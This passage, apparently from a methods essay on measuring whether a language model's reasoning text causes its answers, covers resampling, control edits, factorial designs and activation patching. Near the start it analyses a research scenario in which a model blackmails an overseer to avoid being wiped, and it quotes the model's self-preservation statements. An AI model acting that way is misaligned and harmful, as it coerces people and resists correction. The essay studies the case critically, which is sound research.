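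The simplest version compares all the resampled runs with the original. But the model may write much the same thing again. Suppose 80 of 100 new sentences also mention the team and leave A at 90%, while the other 20 don't and lower A to 60%. The overall figure is 84%, which makes a 30-point effect look like 6 points. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only new sentences with a sufficiently different meaning:

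importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is its replacement, A is the answer with the original sentence, A′ is the answer after resampling, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs in the data. This cut-off is relative, so even quite similar sentences can count as different.

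The reason may also return later. The model might replace the sentence about the team with one about salaries and then bring up the team in the next paragraph. Macar and colleagues define resilience as the number of times they have to resample before an idea stops reappearing. They resample from the original sentence and look for the most similar sentence in the new text. If it is similar enough, they add one to the count and resample again from that sentence. They stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of attempts.

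Their second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only runs in which the idea never comes back:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their importance on the second measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 means that a probability of 90% changes by about two percentage points, or a probability of 50% by about three. Planning sentences had higher importance. Inserting more statements about self-preservation, whether hand-written or resampled, also made almost no difference.

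Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements look more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail. They also call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is at work in current models. They are right to be cautious, because the experiment is good evidence that the explicit declarations did little but weak evidence about the motive. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt throughout, so self-preservation could influence the model without a sentence declaring it. Planning sentences can also express the aim. One of the paper's examples proposes threatening Kyle "unless he cancels the wipe", which a filter that looks for statements resembling "My primary goal is survival" could easily miss.

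### Whether resampling is surgical

The random draw of a replacement sentence depends only on the earlier text, so the researcher can validly compare the effects of two whole sentences. She could do the same with hand-written ones. The advantage of resampling is that it produces sentences the model might write, about as often as the model would write them, which gives sensible weights for an average over many replacements.

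The difficulty returns when she sorts the sentences by meaning. Suppose half of 100 resampled sentences mention the team. Of these 50, 40 also state that A is the stronger candidate, compared with 10 of the 50 that don't mention the team. Suppose also that the model recommends A 90% of the time after such a statement and 50% of the time otherwise, and that mentioning the team has no effect. The model will then recommend A after 82% of the sentences that mention the team and 58% of those that don't. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the statements that A is stronger. Sentences with different meanings may also differ in length, detail or confidence. Resampling avoids inserting text the model didn't write, but she still needs control edits for these features.

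#### Keeping only the runs where the reason never returns

The second importance measure has another problem because it selects runs by what happens after the edit. The following example uses invented numbers and isn't from Macar and colleagues.

Suppose the sentence about the team has no effect, and the model recommends A 60% of the time with or without it. The researcher replaces the sentence and generates 100 continuations. In half of them, the model discusses work experience and recommends A 90% of the time. In the other half, it discusses languages and recommends A 30% of the time. The team comes up more often when the model discusses work experience, but mentioning it never changes the recommendation.

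| After the replacement | All runs | Recommend A | Runs where the team never returns | Recommend A in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses work experience | 50 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Discusses languages | 50 | 15 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 | 21 (42%) |

In the runs she keeps, the model recommends A only 42% of the time, so the sentence appears to have an effect of 18 points, although its true effect is zero. The runs she discards for mentioning the team include most of the runs about work experience, which favoured A for other reasons. The KL divergence is about 0.066, more than 20 times the largest value for self-preservation in the blackmail experiment.

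The bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose the model recommends A in 78% of runs with the original sentence and 60% with the replacement. If the team is mentioned again in 40 of the 50 runs that discuss languages and 10 of the 50 that discuss work experience, and the researcher discards those runs, 10 runs about languages and 40 about experience remain. The model recommends A in 39 of these 50 runs, which is the same 78% as with the original sentence.

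She can avoid this bias by repairing runs instead of discarding them. Whenever the team comes up again, she keeps everything before that sentence and has the model write a new one in its place. In the first example, the 40 discussions of work experience that mentioned the team would still be about work experience, and the result would be the correct 60%. Each new draw depends only on the text so far, so she is testing a clear rule, which is to make the model write something else whenever it is about to give this reason.

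The resilience procedure of Macar and colleagues appears to work largely in this way, since it resamples from the place where the idea returned. Their formula alone doesn't require this resampling, and applying the formula to finished runs would give the biased version. Even the repair procedure discards runs that still contain the idea after the maximum number of attempts. If most of these runs favour A, some of the bias remains. Researchers should therefore report how many runs they discarded and what the model recommended in them.

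Resampling also takes many more draws when the model nearly always gives the same reason. If only one in 100 new sentences leaves out the team, she needs about 10,000 draws to collect 100 alternatives, and those rare sentences may be unusual in other ways. A carefully written replacement may then be better, provided she reads some of the continuations to see whether the model ignored or corrected it.

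## Control edits and factorial designs, with a worked example

Suppose the hiring model gives the reason about the team in a wordier form: "A has at some point been in charge of a team of ten people, and this is something that the post requires." The researcher replaces this sentence with "A has listed two referees by name, which the form requires." Both candidates have listed two referees, so the new sentence shouldn't favour either of them. She has also removed the stated conclusion, "So A is the stronger choice," from every version. The model recommends A in 80% of runs with the original sentence and in 50% with the replacement. (All the figures for the hiring example are invented.)

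The stated conclusion can't explain this 30-point difference, but length might. The original sentence has 22 words and the replacement has 11.

### Why one edited version is not enough

When a fat-handed intervention affects Y through a third variable, Z, Scheines recommends conditioning on Z. Here Z is length, so the researcher would look separately at the runs with a long sentence and the runs with a short one. But the reason about the team appears in every run with a long sentence and in no run with a short one, so she can't compare runs with and without the reason within either group.

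More runs of the same two texts won't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the length. With 200 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 21 to 39 points. With 20,000 runs it would be much narrower, but it would still be an interval for the combined effect.

She needs texts in which the two features vary separately. One is a control edit that shortens the sentence but keeps the reason: "A has led a team of ten, which the post requires." Another changes the reason but keeps the length: "A has at the end of the CV given the names of two referees, and this is something that the form requires." With the first two texts, these make a factorial design, an experiment that includes every combination of the features under study.

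| | Long (22 words) | Short (11 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason kept | 80% | 68% |
| Reason changed | 62% | 50% |

She can now compare texts of the same length. Changing the reason lowers A's share by 18 points in both the long versions (80 − 62) and the short ones (68 − 50). Shortening the sentence lowers the share by 12 points, whether or not the reason is changed. So changing the reason accounts for 18 of the original 30 points, and shortening the sentence accounts for the other 12.

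The design separates only the features she varied separately. Both long sentences are wordy and indirect, so the 12 points could be due to style instead of the number of words. That doesn't matter if she only wants to know about the reason. The 18 points are the difference between this reason and a remark about referees, so a different replacement might give another figure.

### How precise the estimate is

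If a model recommends A with probability p, the sampling variance of the observed share in n runs is p(1 − p)/n. To get the standard error of a difference between two versions, the researcher adds their variances and takes the square root. For the two short versions, with 200 runs each, this gives

√(0.68 × 0.32/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 8.5 to 27.5 points.

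This calculation uses only half of her data. If she averages the effect over both lengths, the estimate is still 18 points, but it now draws on all 800 runs, so the interval narrows to about 11.6 to 24.4. She can also use the same runs to estimate the effect of length. Two separate experiments would need more runs to estimate both effects as precisely.

She would need more data to find out whether the reason matters equally in long and short sentences. Her estimate of the difference between the two effects is zero, but its interval runs from about −13 to 13 points. The reason's effect could easily be ten points larger at one length than at the other, and she might not detect it with 200 runs per version. She would need four times as many runs to estimate this difference as precisely as the average effect.

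### When the effect depends on length

Now suppose the model recommends A in 78% of runs with the long version that has the changed reason, instead of 62%, and the other three results stay the same. Changing the reason then lowers A's share by 2 points in the long versions and by 18 points in the short ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The interval for the 16-point difference between the two effects is about 4 to 28, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

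No single figure now describes the effect of the reason. The average of 2 and 18 is 10, which is wrong for both lengths. Dividing the original 30 points between the two features doesn't work either, because the result depends on which she changes first:

- If she shortens the sentence first and then changes the reason, 12 points go with length and 18 with the reason.
- If she changes the reason first and then shortens the sentence, 2 points go with the reason and 28 with length.

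The experiment with two versions would have given 30 points in either case. With the shortened control edit as a third version, she would have found 12 and 18 points and still had no sign of a problem, because she needs the fourth text to detect the interaction.

She should therefore report the effect at each length. If she mainly cares about the transcript the model actually produced, the long versions are the relevant ones, and in those the reason made little or no difference. Perhaps any long sentence about A helps A, which leaves little for the reason to add. In Garcia's two-by-two experiment, a correct answer line similarly hid most of the damage done by corrupted reasoning.

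An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. If the model already recommends A 98% of the time, an additional reason can raise this by at most 2 percentage points, however strong it is. Some researchers compare odds instead, which are p/(1 − p) for an event with probability p. In the first table, keeping the reason multiplies the odds of recommending A by about 2.5 in the long versions and 2.1 in the short ones. So the same results show no interaction in percentage points and a slight one in odds. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the data.

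#### Reasons that appear more than once

Repetition can produce an interaction too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that removed or paraphrased a single step while keeping the rest of the reasoning. In the vast majority of cases, this had no meaningful effect on whether the model could reach the answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

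Suppose the hiring transcript mentions the team twice and either mention is enough to persuade the model. Removing only one mention changes nothing, but removing both changes the recommendation. A researcher who edits one sentence at a time would wrongly conclude that the team never mattered. A factorial design that treats each mention as a separate feature would avoid this mistake, because one of its four versions leaves out both mentions.

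Each feature she adds doubles the number of versions. If she varies four features (the two mentions, the length and the level of confidence), she needs 16 versions. She can test a random selection of the combinations instead, but then she usually has to assume that most interactions are small.

### More transcripts instead of more runs

All four versions come from one transcript, so by running them more often the researcher learns more about how the model responds to that transcript, but hardly anything about other job applications. In another application, the post might not require leadership, or B might have led a larger team.

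Suppose she wants to know the average effect of such reasons over many applications, and the true effect varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 15 points. If she uses T transcripts and runs each version of each transcript n times, the variance of her estimate is roughly

(τ² + v/n) / T

where τ is the standard deviation between transcripts, here 0.15, and v/n is the sampling variance within one transcript. For the two short versions above, v is about 0.47. The margins of error for the average effect are then:

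| Transcripts | Runs per version of each transcript | Total runs per version | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | ±31 points |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | ±29 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±12 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±10 points |

Running one transcript a hundred times as often reduces the margin by only two points, while spreading the original 200 runs over 20 transcripts reduces it by more than half. With one transcript, she can't estimate how much the effect varies between transcripts, so she couldn't calculate the ±31 from her own data. She would probably report a margin of 9.5 points, which is correct only for the transcript she tested.

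Her analysis also has to treat runs from the same transcript as related. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help*, do this with a clustered bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all of each question's text pairs together, and recalculate the effect. They repeat this 10,000 times and use the spread of the results to calculate the interval. If they had drawn individual pairs instead, a question with many pairs would have counted as many independent pieces of evidence.

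### Several wordings of each reason

Testing a single wording is as limited as testing a single transcript. The researcher may have measured only the effect of one particular sentence about a team, and another sentence giving the same reason might have a different effect.

Social scientists have this problem when they show people texts and measure the responses. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use the term "latent treatment" for a feature that an experimenter can change only by changing the text, such as whether a campaign advertisement attacks an opponent. Assigning texts at random makes the groups of readers comparable, but the attacking advertisements may also be shorter than the others or contain less about policy.

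With the notation used earlier, where x records whether the text gives the reason and z stands for all the other features that matter, the effect they want to estimate is

Σ [p(1, z) − p(0, z)] P(z)

The sum is over the possible values of z, and P(z) is the fraction of texts with value z. In the factorial design, z is length, and each length has a weight of one half.

Comparing the average response to texts with and without the feature gives this quantity if the other features are statistically independent of the feature under study or don't affect the response on average. Both conditions fail in an example invented by Fong and Grimmer. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in advertisements that don't focus on policy and by 11 in those that do, for an average of 8. But a focus on policy raises turnout, and only a quarter of the negative advertisements have that focus, compared with two-thirds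 of the others. The simple comparison therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though readers were assigned at random.

They recommend writing many versions of each treatment. In an experiment on whether Americans would support protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 versions of the argument that the United States had made a commitment to Hong Kong. They varied how they described the law, when they said it had passed and what they said it protected. Combining these versions with many versions of other arguments made 555,660 possible texts. The argument about the commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100 in 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020.

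The argument often mentioned dates, which may have influenced readers. Because some versions had dates and others didn't, Fong and Grimmer could record this feature afterwards and adjust for it. When they did, the estimates fell slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With only one text per condition, they would have had to run a new experiment. They reviewed 29 survey experiments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, and 97% used a single text per condition.

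The hiring researcher could write 20 sentences that state the team reason and 20 that state the referee reason, varying length, word order and tone in the same way in both sets. If someone later suggests that numerals affect the model, she can mark which sentences contain numerals and adjust for them.

Writing more versions doesn't help if all of them share the same flaw. For example, if every sentence about the team contains "led" or "managed" and no sentence about referees does, these words vary exactly with the reason in all 40 texts, and no adjustment can separate their effects. Fong and Grimmer also warn against adjusting for features that are part of the treatment, such as the negative tone of a negative advertisement, so the researcher still has to decide what belongs to the reason.

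*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the assumption that two texts with the same relevant features may affect one reader differently but get the same average response across readers. Different people's odd reactions to a word then cancel out. An experiment on one language model has, in effect, only one reader, and repeated runs don't cancel out a consistent odd reaction. The researcher can instead average over wordings, and over several models if her question isn't about one in particular.

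More recently, *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) proposed having a language model generate the texts in such experiments. Researchers can then use the model's internal representation of each text to help adjust for features they didn't think of. But this adjustment also requires texts in which those features vary separately from the treatment.

### What the model infers from a sentence

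Two sentences can match in length and style and still lead the reader to different conclusions about things neither sentence mentions. For example, "A has led a team of ten" might suggest that A is older than B, or will expect a higher salary.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, measured this effect in people. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support using force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version, this detail changed respondents' beliefs about all ten background characteristics the researchers asked about. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Any of these beliefs could make someone less willing to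 attack it.

Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave each reader with the same beliefs about the background:

bᵢ(1) = bᵢ(0) for every reader i

where bᵢ(1) is what reader i believes about the background after reading one version and bᵢ(0) what they believe after the other. If the equation fails for beliefs that affect the response, the experiment breaks Woodward's condition M2, because the text affects the response by a route other than the belief under study.

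Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the situation in general terms made little difference. Adding details, such as whether the country was an ally, reduced the differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not in other beliefs. Describing a chance event that decided whether the country was a democracy worked best. In the story, a gunman shot the president, who either survived or died, and if the president died, the army seized power. Since the outcome depended on where the bullet hit, respondents had little reason to think that the two versions of the country had different histories.

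Each remedy can fail. Adding a detail can make the problem worse. If the description places the country in the Middle East, readers can infer more about its likely religion from the word "democracy" than they could without that detail. Too many details can make the country unbelievable, just as too many controls can make a model's reasoning text off-policy. The story about the gunman tests the effect of democracy only in countries that one shooting could turn into a dictatorship.

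In the hiring experiment, every version of the prompt includes A's CV, which already fixes A's age and employment history. The sentence about the team is therefore less likely to change what the model infers about them. The researcher can check this with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. She asks the model, in separate runs after each version, to estimate A's age or expected salary. If the estimates differ between versions, the edit has changed more than she intended. If they don't, she has ruled out changes only in the inferences she asked about.

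She also has to decide which inferences are a problem. If the model infers from A's experience with a team that A is well organised, that inference may be how the reason supports A. Holding the inference fixed would then remove part of the effect she wants to measure. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo questions about characteristics that the factor under study would not affect in reality, so she could ask about A's age but not about A's organisational skill.

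A chance event would be harder to use here. The researcher could write that A's employer chose team leaders by lottery, so that leading a team was no evidence of talent. But she would have to change the CV to match, and she would then be testing a different reason, since an employer may value a team leader chosen by lottery less than one chosen on merit.

### Rewriting a text twice

Writing dozens of matched sentences by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model rewrite the text. That model tends to make other changes, such as correcting spelling or smoothing the style. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found a way to cancel some of these changes. They wanted to know how much a feature such as positive sentiment affects the scores given by reward models, which score the answers of other models during training.

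The usual method compares the original text with a rewritten version that lacks the feature. Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time to put the feature back, and compare the two rewritten versions:

- single rewriting: score(original) − score(rewrite)
- double rewriting: score(rewrite of the rewrite) − score(rewrite)

If the rewriting model always corrects spelling, both texts in the second comparison have correct spelling, and it can't explain the difference between them.

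One test of double rewriting used film reviews and a feature that should have no effect on the score: whether the review starts with a vowel. Spelling mistakes were added only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these misspelt reviews scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because the rewriting model had also corrected the spelling. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Single rewriting would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while double rewriting gives the correct answer of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from single rewriting became more biased as the mistakes became more frequent, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

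In the hiring case, the second rewrite is a control edit. It keeps the reason, along with any other changes the rewriting model makes. If the model recommends A in 80% of runs with the original and 68% with the second rewrite, the 12-point gap shows that rewriting has an effect even when the reason is kept.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriting model shortens the text when it removes the reason and lengthens it when it puts the reason back. The researcher would then compare long text with the reason kept (80%) to short text with the reason changed (50%), and would again get the misleading difference of 30 points.

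The second assumption is that the unintended changes add to the feature's effect and don't interact with it. If the rewriting model always shortens the text, double rewriting compares 68% with 50% and gives an estimate of 18 points. In the first set of results, the feature also has an 18-point effect in the long text that the model originally wrote. In the second set, its effect in that text is 2 points, so the estimate would be wrong for the text she started with.

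The method also needs a feature that makes sense for the text. When the rewriting model had to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". Reasons are also harder to restore than sentiment. A rewriting model can make a negative review positive without knowing anything about the original, but once it has removed the reason about the team, nothing in the text indicates what the reason was, so the researcher has to supply it for the second rewrite. If the model then writes "A has leadership experience", it has restored a vaguer reason than the one it removed.

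### Controls in experiments on reasoning text

Wang and Reid had the reverse of the hiring researcher's problem, because they wanted to know whether longer reasoning text improves answers when its content stays the same.

In their first experiment, they sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same mathematics questions. They paired shorter texts with texts at least 1.5 times as long from the same model that followed the same plan, according to another language model acting as a judge. Because the models wrote all the texts themselves, all of them were on-policy. Longer texts had looked harmful before this matching, mainly because the models wrote more when they were struggling. On a set of difficult problems called MATH-500, the differences in accuracy between the longer and shorter texts after matching were small:

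| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 points | −2.4 points |

Wang and Reid report that the choice of judge doesn't affect their main finding. This is true of the first two rows, but in the third row the estimate changes sign, and the interval for the second judge (−4.6 to −0.2 points) excludes zero. When an experiment relies on a judge to decide which texts have the same content, the choice of judge can change the result.

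Two texts that follow the same plan can also differ in content. The longer texts that succeeded where the shorter ones failed tended to contain more checking of results, while restating and elaborating made no difference. Checking is a reasoning step, so the extra length often included extra reasoning.

In a second experiment, they had models rewrite reasoning texts into concise and verbose versions, then checked whether each version preserved the content, using both a program that relied on the structure of the calculations and a language model. The program rejected more of the verbose versions, and the language model rejected more of the concise ones. For one model on GSM8K, verbose text seemed to raise accuracy by 2.1 points when the program selected the versions and to lower it by 1.9 points when the language model did. The hiring researcher would have a similar problem if her check for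 whether rewrites preserved the reason rejected more short rewrites than long ones. She should report how many of each it rejects.

The effect also depended on which model did the rewriting. On GSM8K, the verbose versions raised OLMo-2-7B's score by 0.6 points when it rewrote its own text and by 4.1 points when a stronger model rewrote it. But the stronger model's verbose versions were generally longer, so the difference may not be due to quality alone.

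To control for length, they padded concise texts with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to that of the concise texts. On all six models, accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with texts of roughly similar length that spelled out the reasoning than with the padded texts. This is fairly strong evidence that length alone doesn't explain the benefit on mathematics problems, although the padded texts were slightly shorter (about 119 words, compared with 139).

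Length seems to matter more in persuasion. *Reasoning or Rambling* (2025) examines whether an AI agent is more persuasive when its message includes its reasoning. The experiments replaced the reasoning with either meaningless padding or a repeated concluding sentence, matching the number of tokens exactly. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the benefit came from length and repetition, though poor or conflicting reasoning still made the agent less persuasive. Padding keeps only the length, whereas the repeated sentence also states the conclusion many times. If a hiring researcher used the repeated sentence as her length control, she would put back the explicit answer text she had removed.

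A control edit can also have unintended effects. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick* (2026) found that shortening a model's earlier reasoning shortened its later reasoning by a median of 39%. To check that rewording alone didn't cause this, the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning while keeping it within 10% of its original length. The length of the later reasoning then hardly changed, which suggests that shortening was responsible, but the paraphrases also reduced the number of correct results from 68 out of 69 to 59. As the paper acknowledges, the control had changed the quality of the text as well as its wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. Von Recum and colleagues had a similar problem with paraphrases that removed expressions of doubt.

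The hiring researcher can check for this kind of damage by paraphrasing the sentence about the team without changing its length or the reason it states. If the model recommends A in 80% of runs with the original and 79% with the paraphrase, rewording probably does little by itself. If the share drops to 65%, she needs to try other paraphrases before using any of them as a control.

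## Narrower changes: single fields and internal activations

Control edits measure the unintended changes that come with an edit. A researcher can also try to make fewer of these changes. She can have the model record its judgements in a fixed format and alter a single field, or she can leave the text alone and alter the internal activations the model computes from it.

### Flipping one entry in a form

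Suppose the prompt makes the hiring model fill in a form before it recommends anyone, with entries such as "A has led a team: yes" and "A speaks French: no". To test the entry about the team, the researcher changes "yes" to "no". Length, tone and position hardly change, and the researcher doesn't have to remove a stated conclusion, because the recommendation comes after the form.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, made edits of this kind with twelve open-weight models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In the RiceChem task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight items true and gave 7 points. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, kept the rest of the form and had the model continue from the words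 "Final grade", it gave 6 points.

In the other three tasks, the model answers sub-questions about a claim, writes a query to check a statement against a table, or traces a short computer program line by line. A fixed rule links the form to the answer in every task, so the researchers know which answer should follow each edit. If the model had filled in the form correctly, they introduced an error. If it had made a mistake, they corrected it. These are the averages over the twelve models:

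| Task | Answer matches the model's own form | Answer matches the edited form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval (program output) | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by the gap between the first and last columns, and conclude that models often appear consistent with a form but don't reliably follow it after an edit. This measure exaggerates the problem. A model that always relied on the rubric but randomly miscounted one time in five would match its own form 80% of the time and both forms 64% of the time, a gap of 16 points even though it never ignored an edit. Comparing the first two columns is fairer. They differ by only 5 points on RiceChem, and on TabFact the models matched the edited form more often than their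 own.

The result for CRUXEval is more convincing. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited trace 17%. The program and its input were still in the prompt, so a capable model could work out the correct output and ignore the edited trace. In the hiring case, A's CV would similarly contradict the edited entry.

Telling the models that someone might have altered the form, and that they should trust it over the prompt, didn't reliably help. With the strongest version of this instruction, Qwen-3 8B's score for matching both forms rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC.

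The models also followed introduced errors more often than corrections. But the researchers corrected forms that the model had got wrong, rather than choosing forms at random, so the corrected forms may have been harder cases.

#### What the form adds

In a further test, the model had to copy its form into a request to a small program, which applied the rule and returned the answer. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule. That may be right, but the program's result counted as the model's decision, so the setup itself made the answer depend on the form and prevented the model from answering directly from the prompt.

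Even an ordinary form may create some of this dependence. A model that has to write "yes" or "no" beside each requirement may base its recommendation on those entries, even if the same points would have had little effect in a free paragraph. The researcher's result then applies to the model when it uses the form. The hiring case also has no fixed rule, so she can't say in advance whether changing one entry should reverse the recommendation.

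She can reduce the conflict with the prompt by choosing an entry that the prompt leaves open, such as "A communicates clearly". If the model writes "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in 40%, both values are on-policy and neither contradicts the CV.

### Replacing activations instead of words

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state. The model consists of layers, and each layer updates the activation at every position. Through a mechanism called attention, it also brings in information from earlier positions. Activation patching means copying activations from one run into another. In the hiring case, it would work like this:

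1. The researcher runs the model on the text with "A has led a team of ten, which the post requires" and records the probability that it recommends A.
2. She runs it on the text with "A has listed two referees by name, which the form requires" and stores the activations. The two sentences must have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.
3. She runs the first text again. At one chosen layer, she overwrites the activations in the sentence about the team with the stored ones from the sentence about referees.
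4. The remaining layers continue from the altered activations, and she records the new probability.
5. She repeats this for other layers and positions.

The words about the team stay in the transcript. If the probability of recommending A falls, the activations she replaced can influence the recommendation. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images and text, adds that showing the activations are necessary would require further interventions.

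The choice of layer matters because information moves between token positions. By a late layer, the positions after the sentence may already hold the information the model uses from it. Replacing the sentence's activations at that layer may then have no effect, even if the sentence was decisive.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching to measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning text (CoT is short for chain of thought). They run a model on a question with reasoning and on the same question without it. They then copy activations from the second run into the reasoning positions of the first, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. For comparison, they patch an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. If Dr is the fall after patching the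 reasoning and Dc the average fall after the control patches, the index for that layer is

CMI = max(0, Dr − Dc) / (Dr + Dc)

Negative falls count as zero, and the index also counts as zero when both falls are tiny. The control patches have the same purpose as a control edit. They should show how much the answer changes from overwriting activations anywhere.

The index is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. If Dr is 0.3 and Dc is 0.1, the index is 0.5, and patching the reasoning would lower a probability of 90% to about 67%. If Dr is 0.003 and Dc is 0.001, the index is also 0.5, but the probability would fall only to 89.7%.

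On 20 questions from the StrategyQA set, the average index over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for phi-4 and 0 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4 is almost four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason increases its dependence on the text, while size alone doesn't. They also warn that a low index doesn't prove that the model bypassed the reasoning, because the information may have moved to other positions at an earlier layer.

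The comparison has more serious problems. The reasoning in the main tests came from the datasets, not from the models. The control positions lie either in the question or in the answer line. Activations in the question are identical in both runs, because the texts haven't diverged yet, so patching them changes nothing. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* leaves out such positions for this reason. A patch in the answer line, however, can disrupt the answer directly. The size of Dc therefore depends partly on where the random positions fall.

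The main patch is also fat-handed. In the StrategyQA prompts without reasoning, the answer line comes right after the question, so the activations copied into the first reasoning positions come from a line that states the answer.

On ten questions about common misconceptions, the index was almost always zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe this as a near-total bypass of the reasoning, but the prompts they print for this test contain only "Let's think step by step" between the question and the answer, so there was no reasoning to bypass.

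### When the model works around an edit

*Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), uses patching to examine what happens inside a model after a text edit. The researchers had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers, and standardised the reasoning for 256 problems. For 111 + 435, the reasoning includes the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed a digit, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641 or 541.

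Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to repeat the total, it followed the altered total about half the time. Kang and colleagues infer that in the other half the model had already determined the answer independently of the reasoning. But the numbers in the last addition were still in the text, so the model may have added them again.

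When they let the model continue freely after an altered step, it usually noticed the error, as the models of von Recum and colleagues did. In a sample of 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3%. In another 23.3%, it reached the right answer by inventing an extra step or ignoring the error.

They then patched the altered number into one layer at a time for one of the addition steps. The model mostly followed the altered number when they patched layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original result when they patched earlier or later layers. A researcher could therefore call the same step faithful or unfaithful depending on which layer she patched. Late patches may fail just because the information has already moved elsewhere in the model. Kang and colleagues think early patches fail because the model detects the error and still has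 time to avoid relying on it.

To test this explanation, they controlled attention. An attention pattern records how much each position draws on each earlier one. They stored patterns from 20 other addition problems and forced the model to use them while it processed an altered step:

| Attention pattern | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from runs with an altered step | 14.7% |
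| Fixed, from runs without an altered step | 73.3% |

Fixing the pattern can't alone explain the high figure, because the second row also has a fixed pattern. The model seems to rely less on a number when it doesn't fit the sum. Changing a digit therefore changes both the number and how well the step fits its surroundings, and the poor fit affects the answer separately.

This is good evidence that text edits can understate how much a model relies on a step in an ordinary run. But the evidence comes from one easy task and mainly one step, and Kang and colleagues found weaker patterns at most of the other steps where the effect appeared. The model also never combines an altered number with undisturbed attention on its own, so the 73.3% doesn't directly measure its normal behaviour.

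### When the answer becomes fixed

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, asked whether models reach an answer before they start writing. They used small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from an activation.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe identified A correctly in 17.9% of problems and B in 50.5%. During the reasoning, the figures were at least 97% for A and 100% for B. Eight other models showed a similar pattern. Probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way, so these results alone don't prove that the answer was absent beforehand.

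Kudo and colleagues patched activations from one problem into another, covering one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the written reasoning the same. Patching activations in the later part of the reasoning often made the model give the other problem's answer, but patching those in the question had little effect.

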